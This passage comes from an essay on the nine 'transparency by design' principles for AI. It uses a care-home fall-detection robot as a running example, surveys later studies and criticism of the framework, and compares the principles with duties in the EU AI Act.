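3. Are the data and methods accurate and statistically reliable?

Controllers would have to pass this test only for high-risk inferences, before using them at scale. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it is hard to verify and is used to make an important decision. People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards, though the controller would not have to change it. A German law on credit scoring, no longer in force, was a partial precedent. It required sound methods and relevant data, and did not allow a prediction to rest on someone's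 address alone.

A nurse can easily verify an alert that a resident has fallen by going to look. But the home could use the same movement data to predict that she will fall often, and then restrict her walking or raise her fees. The second question then becomes much harder, since a resident may accept a camera in her bedroom for emergencies and reasonably object to its use in setting her fees. The third question also becomes much harder, because the 75% and 90% figures are for detecting falls and are no evidence that the system can predict them. A manager would need more than the prediction score to justify the higher fee.

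Principle 6 is to explain the risks and what the organisation does about them. Felzmann and colleagues want this to include bias and system failure as well as privacy. Min and Min describe two opposite problems with alerts. Staff may accept them without enough review, or see so many bad ones that they start to ignore them. Our home could keep its regular rounds and review the false alarms every week. It should tell residents about these measures so they can judge the remaining risk.

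This principle is uncomfortable because the organisation must decide whether to volunteer figures that make its product look worse, when the evidence on whether openness earns trust is mixed. The home has probably chosen badly if families learn about missed falls only after somebody breaks a hip.

### Management: principles 7 to 9

Principle 7 is to allow inspection and audit. The developer keeps records from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision, and has staff who can explain the system and let auditors test it on typical and unusual cases. An auditor of the fall robot might stage the same fall with the lights on and off. Suppose that 20 of the quarter's 100 falls happened in the dark and the robot missed eight of those. It would have detected 60% of the falls in the dark and 97.5% of the others, a difference that can't be seen in the overall detection rate of 90%.

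Auditing can conflict with the data map from the checklist. Kamo and colleagues could count the missed falls only because they had kept video and two researchers had watched it, but a careful privacy plan might require erasing footage within days. One compromise would be to keep footage of a sample of consenting residents for a limited period.

Trade secrets are another obstacle. The model and code in the Japanese study belong to the technology provider, and the researchers could not release them. Felzmann and colleagues point to work by Joshua Kroll and others on systems whose properties outsiders can check without seeing the code or the input data. An audit that only reviews the manufacturer's own summary doesn't meet the principle.

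Principle 8 is to respond to queries and concerns. The authors recommend providing a clearly visible phone number or email address for a qualified person, instead of just a short FAQ or a chatbot, and answering each individual case promptly. They also want technology companies to stop speaking to journalists only "on background". The organisation has to decide whether to pay for someone who both understands the system and can get it changed.

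Many people in a care home can't make the call themselves, so Min and Min recommend that their representatives also have a defined way to contest an alert or the care decision that follows it. If a daughter reports twice that the robot raises an alert whenever her father reaches for his slippers, and the alerts continue, the home has not been responsive, even if it replied politely.

Principle 9 is to report regularly on how widely people use the system, how accurate it is and how it compares with accepted alternatives. The comparison can make a detection rate that looks poor on its own look better. In one case the rate was 52.7%, while staff reported 28.4% of the same falls, though the staff reports contained no false alarms.

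The organisation chooses which figures to publish and how often, and it can easily choose misleading ones. The systematic review *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* found that recorded fall rates were sometimes higher where hospitals and care homes used detection systems, and attributed this to more complete recording. A home that published only its number of falls could look more dangerous just because it had started recording more of them.

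A single "accuracy" figure would be worse. Kamo and colleagues did not calculate how often their system was right that no one had fallen, because continuous monitoring provides no meaningful number of non-falls to count. If our robot's manufacturer advertised 99.9% accuracy, it would probably have reached that figure by counting all the hours in which nothing happened.

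## How the proposals have been used, tested and criticised

The 2020 paper ends with an invitation for feedback on its principles. In late June 2026 the University of Galway's research portal listed 485 citations of the paper in Scopus, a database of academic publications. At the start of May it listed 323 for *Transparency you can trust*.

Many of those citations probably involve little use of the proposals. For example, *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025), a review of language models, lists the 2020 paper in its bibliography, but that alone doesn't show that anyone applied a principle. No published study appears to have tested all nine principles together, such as by comparing a team that followed them with one that didn't. So far, a few works have borrowed parts of the papers, and some research on developers is relevant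 to whether the rest could work.

### What later works took from the papers

In *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education* (2022), Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin wrote a long checklist for companies that sell AI to schools. They describe the 2020 framework in one short paragraph and highlight its principle that transparency is an integrative process. In keeping with that principle, their checklist follows a product from data collection to deployment, but they built it mainly from datasheets, model cards and factsheets, which are standard documents describing datasets, models and finished AI services respectively.

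They tried out these documents while developing a tool for a training organisation, then interviewed nine educators, five school technology experts and four AI practitioners. The interviewees found the checklist useful, and nine of the 18 asked for a copy. This is weak evidence, because people who agree to discuss a framework tend to be polite about it, and nobody measured whether the checklist helped schools choose better products.

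The index also fits awkwardly with the idea of adapting information to its audience. Each of its three tiers adds to the one before, so a system counts as transparent to parents only if it meets every requirement for AI researchers, including the values of its training settings, and also explains itself in plain sentences. Read literally, this means parents would get the longest document, though the company may only have to keep the technical details on file.

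Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, draw more on the relational view than on the framework, which they mention in half a sentence. They quote the 2019 paper's statement of that view and combine it with other relational accounts. They write about AI systems in public services, such as those that issue parking fines or decide on benefits. They call transparency meaningful if it connects with people's lived experience, if it is technically feasible, and if people can act on it.

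The condition about action extends the relational view. It covers contesting a decision and finding out that you belong to a group the system treats badly, which you cannot learn from an explanation of a single decision, such as your own parking fine. The proposal is conceptual, so it does not test the relational view.

Hosain, Anik and colleagues (2023) reuse the nine principles most closely and with the least credit. Their paper, *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability*, proposes a "compliant-by-design" model with eight parts. Several of these match the 2020 principles in order and content, and some passages follow the earlier paper sentence by sentence. Felzmann and colleagues wrote that the "intended target audience of the transparency principles is primarily engineers", and the 2023 paper has "The transparency principles' primary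 intended audience is engineers." At one point Hosain and colleagues describe what "they" discuss without saying who "they" are. The corresponding sentence in the 2020 paper follows one that names Wachter and Mittelstadt.

Hosain and colleagues cite the 2020 paper only once, in a later passage about documenting datasets. They give no source for the ideas in the passages that resemble it. Other parts of their model list technical measures that aren't in the 2020 paper, such as error analysis and continuous monitoring. Hosain and colleagues report no trial of the model with developers or users, so this reuse adds no evidence that the principles work.

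### Language models and agents

Recent work on language models often shares the four authors' ideas without drawing on their papers. In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) present a tool for auditing language models and describe transparency as a relation between information and its audience. In their example, an engineer can read a model's token probabilities, but the same numbers are useless to a compliance officer who must certify that the model hasn't invented medical claims. This is very close to the four authors' relational view, but Lucas and colleagues credit it to two other groups of researchers, led by Upol Ehsan and Q. Vera Liao. A relational account of transparency is therefore not enough on its own to show the four authors' influence.

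*Disclosure By Design* (2026) evaluates whether conversational systems reveal that they are AI when users ask. It recommends building this disclosure into the model's behaviour instead of relying on a label in the interface. This fits transparency by design's principle of acting early, but covers only one fact about the system.

The principles are harder to apply to systems made of several cooperating models, or agents. According to *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, developers of existing transparency methods mostly had non-agentic systems in mind, and agents add new kinds of opacity when they delegate tasks and pass messages to each other. Suppose a bank used one agent to read payslips, another to estimate risk and a third to write the refusal letter. The third could write a fluent explanation without access to the reason for the refusal. The principles on documentation and audit would still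 apply, but the bank would have to record every exchange between the agents, and the 2020 paper has no guidance on how to do that.

### The authors' caveats and what developers report

Felzmann and colleagues meant their framework as an aid to reflection, somewhere between general ethical guidelines and technical implementation. They wrote that it is not a methodology in the narrow sense, because it contains no technical tools that a developer could apply directly. They also thought that it needed testing with developers, engineers and business practitioners, and that organisations might not adopt it if their incentives discouraged it.

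The best evidence on the first caveat concerns a different document, IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022. It sets six levels of transparency for users, from almost none at level 0 to a continuous explanation that adapts to the user at level 5. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them, using a late draft of the standard. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 in one of two scenarios from the standard, content moderation or a company that scores loan applicants.

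Only four of the 22 found the level appropriate. Eleven accepted it under certain conditions, and seven rejected it. More than half thought the levels weren't detailed enough to implement. One engineer said he couldn't tell whether he had provided "accessible information", because the standard didn't specify who the users were or what they needed to know.

The loan scenario went worse than the moderation one. One product manager thought an applicant who learned why the lender refused her, but not what she could do about it, would just be frustrated. The engineer imagined a malicious colleague choosing the most offensive of several true reasons for a refusal, which would still have satisfied the standard.

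If designers find these levels too vague, they would probably find the nine principles too vague as well, because the principles are broader. The principles cover some of what the interviewees found missing, since they include identifying each audience first. But the interviewees wanted worked examples, and the 2020 paper has few.

The sample was small and most of the interviewees worked in France, often at small companies. Eighteen of the 22 used no standards for the parts of a system that users see, so some of their dislike may have come from unfamiliarity. Still, 30 of the 36 people who answered the question in the survey agreed that designing for transparency is important. When asked what would stop them from implementing the levels, 24 of the 40 named lack of time and 18 named a clash with other priorities.

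Those obstacles support the authors' caveat about incentives, and so does *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 builders of AI systems and interviewed seven more. They found that leaders rarely made transparency a priority, partly because they faced little legal pressure. Builders concentrated on accuracy and debugging and had little confidence in the available explanation tools. Only 19 people finished the survey, so its percentages are rough. All of the respondents already worked on transparency, so builders in general have probably given it less thought.

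One of its results is relevant to the duty to explain a system's criteria. Of 24 builders, 92% said they knew which metric their system was optimised for, but only 68% of the 25 who answered the next question thought that this metric matched the system's stated goal. A company in the other 32% could sincerely describe the system's goal and still mislead people about what the system does.

Customers don't push developers to be transparent either. The AI practitioners whom Chaudhry and colleagues interviewed said they put little effort into transparency because schools didn't ask for it. The school technology experts relied on regulations such as the GDPR to protect them.

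### Metrics instead of principles

Karanxha and Ofem (2025), in *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, want developers to measure transparency. They reviewed 28 studies that proposed or applied ways of evaluating it. Nine relied mainly on checklists and five on qualitative judgments about scenarios. Nineteen referred to legal or ethical frameworks, but few traced what they measured to a specific obligation. Karanxha and Ofem excluded papers that discussed transparency only in concept, which would probably rule out the paper on the nine principles. They criticise the general approach rather than Felzmann and her colleagues in particular.

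In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), Georgios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a 26-item questionnaire with 1,223 participants in three languages. It measures how explainable, predictable and illegible a robot seems to people. Developers could use it in the user tests that the robot checklist calls for, which would make different designs easier to compare.

But the questionnaire measures perceived transparency, so a care robot that gives a confident but wrong account of why it raised an alert might score well. The developer would still need to check whether the nurse's beliefs about the robot are true, and the right questions for that depend on the robot. The best defence of principles against metrics is that somebody has to decide what people ought to understand before anyone can measure whether they understand it.

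### Objections to the framework

Schor and colleagues come closest to criticising the 2020 paper by name. They quote it as one of several attempts to support designers, and remark that these attempts generally don't target end users. This seems slightly unfair, because the paper describes the people whose data a system processes as a primary audience. The remark is fairer as a comment on emphasis, since the paper has much more on what to disclose than on what a user would see on the screen.

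**Engineers can't carry out all nine principles.** Felzmann and colleagues intended them mainly for engineers, but an engineer usually can't hire someone to answer the phone, publish performance reports or change how the company treats journalists. Under the ninth principle, a system's designers should report on its uptake and accuracy, but the manufacturer of a fall detector may not have those figures, which the care home holds. Three participants in Schor's study doubted that transparency for users was part of their job.

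The best reply is that engineers make the early choices that everyone else depends on, such as what the robot logs. The paper also mentions organisational stakeholders throughout, so it doesn't make engineers solely responsible. Still, it would be easier to apply if it assigned each task to the developer, the deployer or their managers. The GDPR's rule on data protection by design, on which the paper's proposal is modelled, makes the controller responsible.

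**People can't want transparency about something they don't know exists.** The proposed definition of optimal transparency is adapted from the psychologist Irwin Altman, who held that privacy is best when the level a person has matches the level she wants. Transparency is likewise optimal when the desired and achieved levels match. But most participants in the Facebook study didn't know that an algorithm was choosing their posts. Someone in that position may want no transparency and get none, which the definition counts as optimal. The same applies to the schools that never asked their suppliers for any. A company could even reach the optimum by lowering people's expectations.

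A defender could point out that the principles require disclosure even if nobody asks for it, and that the authors admit an optimum is hard to negotiate among groups with different expectations. The definition could also refer to what people would want if they knew what the system was doing. That would fix the logical problem, but someone would then have to find out what informed people want, for instance by telling a sample of users about the algorithm before asking them. I expect the answers to vary a lot between a music service and a lender.

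**Accurate systems may not need to be opaque.** The 2020 paper includes the claim that developers must trade accuracy against interpretability, because more accurate systems are harder to interpret. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already disputed this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that with structured data and meaningful variables, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and criminal history, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. She also argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model can misrepresent what the model computes.

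Rudin was criticising the general assumption of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, not the framework, which didn't exist yet. Mozilla similarly advises builders to consider interpretable models wherever a decision must be traceable. Rudin's argument is strongest for data like a bank's records of income, debts and payment history, so the bank should have to show that its opaque model is better before it uses a trade-off to justify it.

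The argument is weaker for language models and for the fall detector, which works from images. A short list of rules is unlikely to recognise a person sliding out of a wheelchair as well as a neural network does. Even so, Felzmann and colleagues' first principle would be stronger if it required developers to build an interpretable model as well and measure the difference.

In *AI transparency: a matter of reconciling design with critique* (2020), Tomasz Hollanek argued that design tends to hide things, and that revealing them takes critique, which examines the power structures behind a technology. His objection applies to the whole idea of transparency "by design", not specifically to the nine principles. A care robot might have a button that explains its last alert. Residents who press it would learn about the alert, but not whether the home bought the robot to employ fewer night staff.

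Felzmann and her co-authors could answer that their 2019 paper already warned about disclosure as performance, and that their principles give auditors and journalists access. This meets part of the objection, since an outsider with access could ask about the night staff. But a designer employed by the manufacturer has little reason to raise the question, and none of the nine principles clearly requires it.

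### Whether the principles have become law

Felzmann and colleagues hoped that their principles might eventually enter the law, as privacy by design had done. They also saw regulation as a way round the problem of incentives. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, only five months after the paper appeared, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Several of its duties resemble the principles:

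| Principle | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Be proactive | Article 13: design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret their output | Covers only high-risk systems |
| 2. Integrate and document | Article 11: technical documentation | Mainly for authorities |
| 3. Address each audience | Articles 13, 50 and 86: deployers, people who interact with AI, people affected by decisions | Each group gets different information, under different conditions |
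| 4. Explain the data | Article 13: information on input and training data, where appropriate | Goes to deployers, not the public |
| 5. Explain and justify criteria | Article 86: the main elements of a decision | No duty to justify the criteria to the person |
| 6. Disclose risks | Article 13: known and foreseeable risks | Goes to deployers |
| 7. Allow audits | Article 12: automatic logs | No general access for researchers or journalists |
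| 8. Respond to queries | Article 86: an explanation on request | No duty to answer the wider public |
| 9. Report regularly | Article 13: accuracy figures in the instructions | No regular public reports on performance |

The resemblance is not evidence that the paper influenced the Act, since both drew on the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group. The four authors cite those guidelines, and Karanxha and Ofem describe them as influential in shaping the Act. Duties to document a system and disclose its risks are also common in older product safety law.

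If the care home's fall detector counted as high-risk, Article 13 would require the manufacturer to give the home instructions that include the detector's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may fail. The home would then have to decide what to tell residents, and the robot checklist could still help with that.

Article 86 matters more to the refused loan applicant, because the Act treats most credit scoring as high-risk. She can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right that the Court of Justice confirmed in 2025, this right doesn't require a solely automated decision, so it can apply when a loan officer genuinely weighs the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

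She may have to wait. Under the original Act, most of these duties were to start in August 2026. The amendment that received final approval in June 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 13, to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before then.

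Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on whether such a notice gives people what they need. One group talked to a chatbot with no label. Another saw the Commission's "AI generated" badge and a reminder throughout the conversation that they were chatting with an AI. A third group's notice added that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion using facts, evidence and expert opinions. Disclosing these instructions made the chatbot less persuasive. Article 50 requires the provider to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but not that it is trying to persuade anyone.
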